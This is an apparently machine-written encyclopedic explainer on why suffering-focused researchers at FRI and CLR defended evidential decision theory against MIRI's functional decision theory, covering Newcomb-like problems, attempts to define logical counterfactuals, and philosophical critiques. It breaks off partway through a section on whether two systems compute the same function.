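# Why suffering-focused researchers defended evidential decision theory against functional decision theory

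## The three decision theories and the researchers who compared them

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Most decision theorists agree that she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it, so she considers what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which is more recent, she chooses the output of her decision function that would have the best results, counting its effects everywhere that function is computed.

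FDT comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. From about 2010, several researchers whose main concern was reducing suffering argued for EDT, or something close to it, against FDT and its predecessors. They worked at or near the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The three theories lead to the same act in most everyday choices, but they differ in Newcomb-like problems, where an act is evidence about something it does not cause.

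### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in box B only if it expected her to one-box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the paper that introduced FDT, sets the predictor's reliability at 99%.

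An evidential agent calculates her expected payoff conditional on each choice. If she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the evidential value of one-boxing, but give the correct $990,000 for the same sum under FDT.) With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

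A causal agent reasons that the predictor has already acted, so nothing she does now can change what is in the box. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. A competent predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so she usually gets only $1,000. Defenders of CDT know that their agents end up poorer. They usually answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that a rational person can do nothing about that once the boxes are in front of her.

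### One formula, three ways of supposing an act

Yudkowsky and Soares show that all three theories fit a single formula for the expected utility of an act a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a; x) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the value of an outcome to the agent, x stands for what she has observed, and P(o if a; x) is the probability of the outcome on the supposition that she does a. The theories disagree only about how to read the "if". Write V for the utility of whatever outcome occurs and E for the expected value. The agent then picks the a that maximises one of these quantities:

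- EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The vertical bar means "given". In the EDT line, the agent treats "I do a" as news and revises every belief it bears on, including beliefs about the past. (She must give each act a probability above zero, since she cannot condition on an event she has ruled out.) The "do" in the CDT line comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. To apply it, the agent stipulates that her act is a and recalculates only the act's effects. The prediction is not one of those effects, so p stayed fixed in the causal calculation.

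Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two readings with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we can infer that she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, with everything else unchanged, she would have been poorer. Causal and functional theorists hold that only the second kind of supposition, a counterfactual, should guide choice.

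FDT applies Pearl's operation to a different node, the output of the agent's own decision procedure, written FDT(P, G, x). P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what, with mathematical facts among its nodes. The argument for choosing this node uses a comparison with calculators. Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both displays depend on the same sum, even though neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call two events subjunctively dependent when both depend on the output of the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours match without any such dependence, and a buyer who had chosen a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

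A predictor who has modelled the agent accurately has, in effect, already run her decision procedure. So when a functional agent supposes that the procedure outputs "one-box", she supposes both that she takes one box and that the predictor very likely foresaw it. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as the evidential agent's. Newcomb's problem therefore gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) make this point in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, even though they think EDT is mistaken on other grounds.

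FDT has a problem that the other two theories avoid. A function that outputs "one-box" on a given input does so of logical necessity, so an agent that asks what would follow if the function output "two-box" needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a computation gave an output that it cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such claims.

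### A copy and a lesion

The second standard case replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological duplicate must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. The causal agent defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defection pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. The evidential agent cooperates because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. The functional agent also cooperates, because one function determines both choices. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the problem has the same structure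 as Newcomb's. It became the model for later arguments about cooperation with distant agents because it requires only two agents who think alike, not a superhuman predictor.

EDT and FDT seem to recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. A lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, in 99% of those who have it, a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent must decide whether to smoke without being able to observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. This is a medical Newcomb problem, in which a gene, lesion or similar cause links act and outcome, and there is no predictor. Causal and functional agents smoke, since neither the act nor the decision function influences the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares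 hold that an evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though that verdict depends on how much she already knows about her own desires.

Many philosophers had thought that a consistent agent must treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem alike, and either one-box and abstain or two-box and smoke. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that even a causal agent can recognise a difference between them when she considers committing to a choice in advance. She will commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, because her commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. She has no reason to commit to abstaining from smoking, because no commitment will remove a lesion. Yudkowsky concluded that a good theory should let the agent both one-box and smoke, and he set out to build one.

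### From timeless to functional decision theory

The result was timeless decision theory (TDT), which he published in 2010 through the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Under TDT, agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they implement, according to *Timeless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. Wei Dai had already proposed a rival, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. Under UDT, an agent does what she would have committed herself to do before making any observations.

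UDT does better than TDT in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her a much larger sum, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. A TDT agent who has seen the coin land tails refuses to pay. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI cites this failure as the reason TDT gave way to its successors. The exchange, which Bensinger posted online, took place around August 2021 between researchers at MIRI and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

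The FDT paper followed in October 2017 and was revised in May 2018. Bensinger describes "FDT" as a new label for the family of theories around UDT, a name that by then covered too many different proposals. Soares added that Wei Dai disliked the paper's reliance on causal-style graphs and preferred an approach closer to evidential conditioning. As Soares remembered it, Dai declined to be a co-author partly for that reason. TDT, UDT and FDT are known collectively as the logical decision theories. Before October 2017, EDT's defenders wrote about TDT and UDT, and their arguments from that period apply to FDT only to the extent that it shares the feature they criticize.

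### Garrabrant's three distinctions

Because the label covers so much, "FDT or EDT?" combines several questions. In the same conversation, Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, separated them into three yes-or-no choices and pictured the possible theories as the cells of a 2 × 2 × 2 cube.

One choice is between conditional probabilities and counterfactuals, the difference between the EDT and CDT lines above.

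The theories also differ in how an agent uses her observations. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that the predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. If she sees that both are full and updates on this, as ordinary EDT and CDT do, she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best given her beliefs before the observation. Under those beliefs, a policy of taking both boxes nearly always means an empty box B, so she leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. In the EDT and CDT formulas, the observation x comes after the bar, among the things the agent takes as given, while in the FDT formula it appears only as an input to the decision function.

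The remaining choice is whether the agent sees herself as a physical object making one movement or as an algorithm that may run in many places. Abram Demski, also of MIRI, explained the algorithmic view as advice to think as if you controlled all your instances and not just one. An evidential agent often behaves the same way without seeing herself as an algorithm, because she considers whatever correlates with her act, including her copies. But she also considers correlations that no shared algorithm explains, such as the one between the lesion and her act.

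The table places the theories on the three axes. It uses the 2017 paper's formulation of FDT and, for UDT, Soares's description of Wei Dai's preference.

| Theory | How the agent supposes an option | Observations | What she takes herself to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Counterfactual | Updates | Physical object |
| EDT | Conditional probability | Updates | Physical object |
| TDT | Counterfactual | Updates | Algorithm |
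| UDT | Conditional probability | Updateless | Algorithm |
| FDT | Counterfactual | Updateless | Algorithm |

FDT differs from ordinary EDT in every column, but a person can accept some of its entries and reject others, and its own proponents treat some as optional. Bensinger recalled that the paper was supposed to stay neutral between conditionals and counterfactuals, and used the counterfactual version because it was easier to explain to philosophers. A footnote in the paper mentions an "evidential version of FDT" that some functional theorists hope for. Demski regarded updatelessness and counterfactuals as open debates, and only the algorithmic view as more or less settled among people who had thought about it at length. Garrabrant had some sympathy for an updateless EDT for agents who identify with their algorithm, a theory the table doesn't list by name.

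EDT's defenders were also selective about which parts of the package they criticised. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein (2017) criticised the logical theories for discarding evidence that comes from causes such as genes, but put off the question of updatelessness. This objection applies to the counterfactual and algorithmic parts of the package, but not to the updateless part.

### The people and their institutes

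Suffering-focused ethical views prioritize reducing suffering over other aims, such as creating more happiness. These views do not entail a decision theory, so a suffering-focused agent can follow causal, evidential or functional decision theory. The arguments for EDT therefore have to hold independently of suffering-focused ethics.

FRI began work in July 2013, according to EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. When it announced its new name on 6 March 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said its aim was a research community that works on risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks. According to LessWrong's *Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*, these include the possible suffering of digital minds as well as of humans and their descendants.

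Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce the suffering of animals, people and possible digital minds, was the first of the group to lean towards EDT, though he was not certain of it. Caspar Oesterheld, now at Carnegie Mellon University, followed, and posted on medical Newcomb problems in June 2015. His *A comprehensive list of decision theories* (2017) aims to list every proposal he could find, including unpublished ones, with CDT and EDT as the two main rivals. Johannes Treutlein wrote his defence of EDT while working for FRI, and said in it that he was "not overly confident" in his analysis.

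Two more writers joined the debate after the FDT paper appeared. Sylvester Kollin published *FDT is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT* in September 2022. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni argued for an evidential agent who revises her beliefs on her observations, including those about who and where she is. He was defending a part of ordinary EDT that Treutlein had left undecided.

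Individual researchers held these views. In describing its own work, CLR treats decision theory as a research subject. *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* lists it beside metaethics and forecasts of AI progress, which does not commit the institute to a particular theory. The nearest thing to an institutional position concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that an agent should promote distant agents' values because doing so is evidence that similar agents promote hers. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the ECL literature, researchers at FRI and CLR did some of the work on ECL, but it is not currently one of the institute's priorities.

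Not everyone at MIRI opposed EDT. Garrabrant called it "obviously philosophically correct", in the same way that he thought Bayesian reasoning about evidence was correct, and described CDT as an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. But he thought the structure of CDT came closer to handling a practical problem, which is that real agents are part of the world they reason about and never reason ideally.

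## MIRI's search for a definition of logical counterfactuals

FDT depends on logical counterfactuals, and between 2014 and 2017 MIRI researchers tried to work out what these mean. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, so a logical counterfactual is a counterpossible about the output of a computation.

### Why MIRI wanted logical counterfactuals

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein start with a deterministic program inside a deterministic environment, such as an algorithm in a virtual world. To choose well, the program has to compare the action it will select with alternatives that its own code rules out.

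Classical logic doesn't provide a definition, because in classical logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose a program outputs "one-box". Then "if the program outputs 'two-box', the agent gets a million dollars" is true, and so is "if the program outputs 'two-box', the agent gets nothing". A reasoner who has proved that the program one-boxes can prove both, since anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion).

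People nevertheless seem able to tell sensible counterpossibles from silly ones. Soares and Fallenstein's example uses the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. If P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That claim would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP, although formally it would then be no more valid than its opposite.

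MIRI could have avoided the difficulty by accepting CDT or EDT, but Soares and Fallenstein rejected both. In their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They objected that a causal agent decides to defect by considering cases in which two identical programs give different outputs. They concluded that the agent should instead suppose that the algorithm's output changes.

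Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave their reasons for rejecting EDT in a longer companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives every act but one a probability of zero, which leaves an evidential agent unable to evaluate the others. With a little uncertainty, the conditional probabilities are defined but can still mislead. Suppose an agent will almost certainly take an inferior act, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum for a reset, so the best act looks worse than it is.

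Soares and Fallenstein wanted to define the best available action, even if the definition used procedures that no real computer could run. Practical programs could then approximate that definition.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

Their first attempt extends Pearl's causal graphs. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, they draw one node for the output of the algorithm that both players run. Arrows go from this node to each player's act, and from the acts to the agent's utility. As in the later FDT paper, the agent intervenes on the algorithm's node. Setting it to "cooperate" gives her a utility of 2 and setting it to "defect" gives her 1, so she cooperates.

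Soares and Fallenstein could not say how to draw the graph from a description of the world, although the calculation is easy once the graph is drawn. A detailed physical description mentions transistors and molecules, not decisions. A causal theorist already has to group many of these parts into a single "act" node, which is hard if, say, the agent has spread itself over several machines. Anyone drawing a logical graph also has to separate the algorithm from the hardware that runs it, and to recognise the same algorithm elsewhere, even if the second copy is disguised or written in another programming language.

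Finding every exact copy of the agent's algorithm would still not be enough, because her decision can also depend on how strong a logical connection is. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph for this case needs an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's act, and another to that act from a source of randomness. With the payoffs they use, cooperation is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defection 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If the opponent matched her only 70% of the time, the values would be 1.4 and 1.6, and she should defect.

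It is also unclear how a change at one logical node should spread to the others. The change must affect an algorithm that refers to the agent, such as "do what she does 80% of the time". But some algorithms correlate with the agent's algorithm without referring to it, and some agents rely on a rough model of her behavior. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for these cases and wanted a better account of how "changing" one logical fact could "affect" another.

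### Searching for proofs

Their second attempt does without a graph. They treat the environment as a program, E(), which contains the agent's program, A(), and computes an outcome. The consequences of an act are then theorems about E(). The agent looks for these theorems in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. It proceeds as follows:

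1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the best outcome, o, and check for each available act, a, whether PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = o".
3. Do the first act for which such a proof exists. If there is none, move on to the next-best outcome.
4. If no outcome on the list yields a proof, do the act that comes first in alphabetical order.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent starts with the outcome worth 3. Since the twins always act alike, PA has no proof that either act leads to it. The agent moves on to the outcome worth 2, finds a proof that cooperation leads to it, and cooperates. Nobody has to locate the copies beforehand, because a proof about E() covers every place where A() occurs.

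The procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accept this in a definition. They are more concerned that the agent can recognise a good act only if PA can prove what the act leads to. Such a proof may be impossible if the environment involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

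The agent can also lose by predicting too well, as in a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this, so he writes 9 and expects the agent to adapt. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, so the agent gets $1 and the human gets $9.

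The proof search can go wrong even in very simple cases. Suppose a program can return High, Med or Low, for outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, but its entire code is "return Low". Someone uses the proof search to find the best act available to this program. PA can prove that the program does not return Med, so by the principle of explosion it can also prove "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search reaches Med before High, it reports Med as the best act. Such a proof is called spurious because it depends only on the act's impossibility, not on what the act would bring about. Soares and Fallenstein wondered whether a program this simple has options at all, and asked whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

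### The five-and-ten problem

In that example, the search examined a different program. The five-and-ten problem shows how a spurious proof can mislead an agent that reasons about itself. The agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own code. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". In a simple version of the problem, the agent takes the $5 if PA proves S, and otherwise takes the $10. This looks like a cautious rule, since the agent gives up the larger bill only if it has a proof that the smaller one pays more. But it takes the $5, for the following reasons:

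1. Suppose that PA proves S. Then the agent takes the $5, because its code tells it to.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
3. Therefore, if PA proves S, S is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, since it can represent the agent's code.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever PA can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can also prove S. So PA proves S, and the agent takes the $5.

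The agent proved the conditional "if I take the $10, I get $0", which is true in classical logic because the agent doesn't take the $10. But the agent wrongly treats this conditional as information about what the $10 bill would have been worth.

Soares and Fallenstein's own procedure avoids this mistake because of the order in which it searches. Their agent starts with the best outcome, $10, and looks for an act that provably leads to it. It can prove from the environment's code that taking the $10 bill leads to $10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 bill leads to $10, it would take that bill and receive only $5, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

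Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI gave the general argument in 2014. Suppose PA could prove that the agent will not do a certain act. By explosion, PA could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. The agent would then do either that act, which would contradict the first proof, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So the agent either gets the best outcome or never encounters a spurious proof of this kind. The argument works only if the procedure evaluates its own code, and it doesn't help with the program that always returns Low. Soares and Fallenstein found this failure troubling and doubted that logical implication was the right basis for counterpossible reasoning.

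### The chicken rule

Another remedy, the "chicken rule" (also known as playing chicken with the universe), adds a step to the start of the agent's code. Before it compares any outcomes, the agent checks, for each available act, whether PA proves that it will not do that act. If it finds such a proof, it does the act immediately.

If PA's axioms are true, the agent never has to act on this rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. PA therefore has no such proof. The same holds for the agent's other options, so the agent cannot prove in advance that it will reject an option and then use explosion to derive arbitrary consequences of taking it.

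With this rule the agent takes the $10. Suppose again that PA proves S, which implies that taking the $10 yields $0. PA also proves from the environment's code that taking the $10 yields $10, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. But then the chicken rule would make the agent take it, so PA cannot prove S. Löb's theorem no longer applies because the earlier argument fails at its first step. The chicken rule acts first, so a proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5.

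The rule removes one kind of bad proof, but it doesn't explain what makes a logical counterfactual true. It also protects only agents whose code contains it. An agent that reasons with probabilities can be almost certain, without a proof, that it won't do something. A later puzzle called Troll Bridge raises new problems in that situation.

Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, regarded the rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten something. Leong, who was not writing for MIRI, proposed that the agent really should forget. In the five-and-ten problem, it would forget that it maximises utility and remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p describes a possible agent, so comparing them involves no impossible suppositions. The expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), which is highest when p is zero.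 The difficulty is then to choose what the agent should forget. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, it also has to forget that it can see the million. Leong had no general method for choosing, and described the work as mainly informal.

### What the FDT papers leave undefined

In the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares first write down the theory they would ideally like to have. On observing x, the agent chooses the a that maximises

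E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

The "true" operator would take any logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities to fit a scenario in which the sentence holds. It could be used to ask, for instance, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not clear how to define this operator, so their final formula relies on the graph G, which must already show how each logical fact bears on everything else. The first of the 2015 attempts lacked such a graph, and the theory now takes it as an input.

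Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT also takes its graph as given. But Pearl had explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody had done the same for logical structure. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and say that it may have no satisfactory solution within Pearl's framework.

They also considered avoiding impossible suppositions by having an agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To keep the prediction consistent with her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor predicting as if her actual function behaved like the new one, which is again an impossible supposition.

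Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a definition as a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. But the mathematicians do not yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has worked out her decision knows that the alternative is false. Soares had been less confident in the earlier papers, where he and Fallenstein wrote that it was unclear whether a satisfactory general method existed, or even whether it was meaningful to ask which laws of logic a counterpossible breaks.

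Soares and Levinstein (2017) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT still needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and a measure of how similar two algorithms are, since a predictor may run only a rough approximation of the agent. They acknowledge that FDT will not succeed without a more developed theory of logical counterfactuals, unless someone finds another way to specify FDT. In their own examples, they think it is clear enough what depends on what.

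One of those examples, Psychopath Button, shows how much can depend on the choice of graph, which FDT's equation does not determine. In this case, which the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she very much wants to live and is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Soares and Levinstein admit that it is less clear how FDT should model this case. They prefer a graph in which her decision algorithm determines whether she is a psychopath, because psychopaths just are people who would act in certain ways. On that graph, pressing the button would make her a psychopath, so she refrains. They also mention a graph in which psychopathy is a fixed condition that influences her acts. Supposing a different output would then leave her probability of being a psychopath unchanged, and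 the argument for refraining would no longer apply.

### Logical induction and later proposals

In the 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein had hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help. A logically uncertain reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's full code without yet knowing what the program outputs. Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI supplied such a theory in 2016 with logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them over time.

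The probabilities work like prices. At a probability of 0.6, a ticket that pays $1 if a sentence is true costs 60 cents. The procedure sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Over time, the prices of provable sentences approach $1 and those of refutable sentences approach zero. The procedure can often recognise a pattern in a program's outputs long before it can prove anything about them.

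An agent that uses logical induction can be unsure what its own program will output, so it can condition on each possible output without dividing by zero. But as the probability it assigns to an act approaches zero, its estimate of what would follow from that act becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers. If the act never happens, bets about its consequences are never settled. Logical induction therefore gives good probabilities for sentences that may turn out to be true, but gives little guidance about what would follow from a sentence the agent already knows to be false.

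In 2025, Demski and colleagues worked on agents that preserve their own properties when they modify themselves, which was another problem from the 2014 paper. Soares and Fallenstein had shown that a causal agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself would first rewrite itself to cooperate, and so abandon CDT. Knowing which decision rules an agent would keep would help to choose between theories, but would not by itself define a logical counterfactual.

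The alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar returned to the definition itself in *Operationalizing FDT*, which he posted on the Alignment Forum on 13 March 2026. His main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and rescues her only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. FDT is supposed to make her pay. But by then she is already in town, and in a logical graph that fact lies downstream of her decision, because the rescue depended on what her algorithm would do. In an ordinary causal graph, she could never have observed something downstream of her act, since it would still be in the future. Hebbar concludes that a logical "do" operator must make the agent forget such observations. Whether it should also cut the arrows that lead into her decision is a separate question, so he distinguishes four possible operators:

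| | She keeps observations that depend on her decision | She forgets them |
|---|---|---|
| **She cuts the arrows into her decision** | Does not pay the driver | Pays the driver (Hebbar's version of FDT) |
| **She leaves the arrows in place** | Does not pay the driver (ordinary EDT) | Pays the driver (a variant of EDT) |

These verdicts assume that she made no earlier commitment to pay. Hebbar finds it unclear which of the two paying operators is better, and is very uncertain whether his intuitions are evidential or based on logical causation. So even with the graph, the dispute between FDT and a forgetful form of EDT would remain open.

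To draw the graph, he proposes to define logical causation through conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent if neither is informative about the other once a third is known. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent's act and the forecast are correlated, but much or all of that correlation should disappear once we know what her decision function outputs. The agent can check for this only if her probabilities are not already close to 0 or 1. Hebbar suggests that an agent who knows too much could return to her earlier beliefs, perhaps those from an earlier day of a logical inductor.

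He also suggests a test that doesn't require such ignorance. Two facts would count as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes a shorter proof than the two separate proofs combined. He would extend this from proofs to looser heuristic arguments. One commenter objected that the test detects only positive dependence, because a proof of one fact can make another easier to prove but can't make it harder, whereas probabilities can also be negatively related.

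Hebbar's procedure still starts with an intuitive guess at the logical graph, which the agent revises until it fits the conditional dependencies. He acknowledges that a proper formalization would eliminate the guess. He adds that patterns of conditional independence do not always single out one graph, but he expects that in a world as rich as ours they will usually show when one fact does not cause another.

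## Doubts that logical counterfactuals can be defined

MIRI's researchers treated defining logical counterfactuals as an open problem, but their critics doubt that it can be solved. There may be no fact about what else would be different if a mathematical truth were false, or about which physical systems compute the same function as the agent. FDT also distinguishes sharply between systems that share a computation and systems that are merely correlated, although real systems resemble one another by degrees.

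Two philosophers outside FRI and CLR have stated these doubts most fully. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) after the editors rejected the paper. Will MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) because few academic decision theorists had discussed FDT in public. Both prefer versions of CDT, so neither was defending EDT.

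### If a mathematical truth were false

The doubt about impossible suppositions has these steps:

1. FDT ranks an agent's options by what would be the case if her decision function gave each possible output.
2. The function has only one output on a given input, so every other supposition is mathematically false.
3. No fact settles what else would be the case if a mathematical falsehood were true.
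4. So no fact settles how FDT ranks the options.

To support the third step, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which a sum from the FDT paper, 6288 + 1048 = 7336, is false. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he thinks either mathematics as a whole would be radically different, or every proposition would be true by the principle of explosion. Either way, he imagines a world without atoms, electrons or anything of value. An agent who reasoned like this about her own decision function would learn nothing about what is in Newcomb's boxes. Until someone supplies a better account of such counterfactuals, MacAskill regards FDT as a "promissory note".

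Yudkowsky and Soares had appealed to the practice of mathematicians, who do reason from impossible suppositions. Schwarz points out that to prove there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept everything that follows, including the final contradiction. By that standard, the supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply anything, even that the opaque box contains a round square.

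He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent. She would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, and arithmetic implies that her supposition is false. She would then be certain of some premises but not of what follows from them, which the probability calculus forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed they could adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to FDT. The theorem derives expected utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preference, but it assumes that supposing an act leaves probabilities coherent.

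Another problem is that a decision function covers many situations at once. Suppose that FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a twin. An agent who imagines that it recommends two-boxing instead must also settle whether it still recommends cooperating. If it doesn't, the losses from defecting against twins may count against two-boxing, and her choice in one problem will depend on outcomes in another. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing general propositions like these, even when they could be true.

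These arguments show that nobody has a method for evaluating logical counterfactuals, but they don't show that there are no correct answers to find. Schwarz says only that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". In comments on MacAskill's draft, Abram Demski of MIRI replied that logical induction goes a long way towards answering the worry about coherence, but conceded that it had so far produced only something closer to an evidential conditional. He also cited a toy theory called modal UDT, in which a deterministic agent derives a set of "possible" worlds from what it can and cannot prove. A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, describes the problem as "mostly settled", but its author had not yet worked out a detailed theory.

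The agent may also be able to avoid the impossible supposition. Schwarz asks why she should not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition is mathematically possible. It conflicts with FDT only because Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent remain certain that she follows FDT whatever she supposes. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek likewise argues that the problem of counterpossibles arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for human agents but may hold for artificial ones.

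Defenders of EDT mostly raised this doubt in passing. In a 2017 comment, shortly before the FDT paper appeared, Caspar Oesterheld wrote that UDT's counterfactuals seemed to come from "some unspecified mathematical intuition module". Sylvester Kollin, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), admitted having no "firm grip" on what causality and correlation mean in logic. This uncertainty also affects the theory Kollin prefers, an updateless form of EDT, because it relies on logical correlations. Neither argued in these texts that logical counterfactuals have no truth to them.

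### Whether two systems compute the same function

To tell what depends on her choice, an FDT agent has to know what implements her decision function, and MacAskill argues that often there is nothing to know:

1. What an FDT agent should do depends on which physical systems implement her decision function.
2. A physical system implements a function only under an interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
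3. Nothing in the system itself makes one interpretation the right one.
4. So no fact settles which systems implement her function, or what she should do.

His example compares a familiar calculator with one from a foreign country that works the same way, except that it shows a minus sign wherever we would expect none and omits it wherever we would expect one. In that country, the minus sign may mean what it means here, or it may mark positive numbers.

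| Sum entered | Familiar display | Foreign display | If "–" means negative | If "–" means positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6288 + 1048 | 7336 | –7336 | Minus 7336 | Plus 7336 |
| 3 – 5 | –2 | 2 | Plus 2 | Minus 2 |

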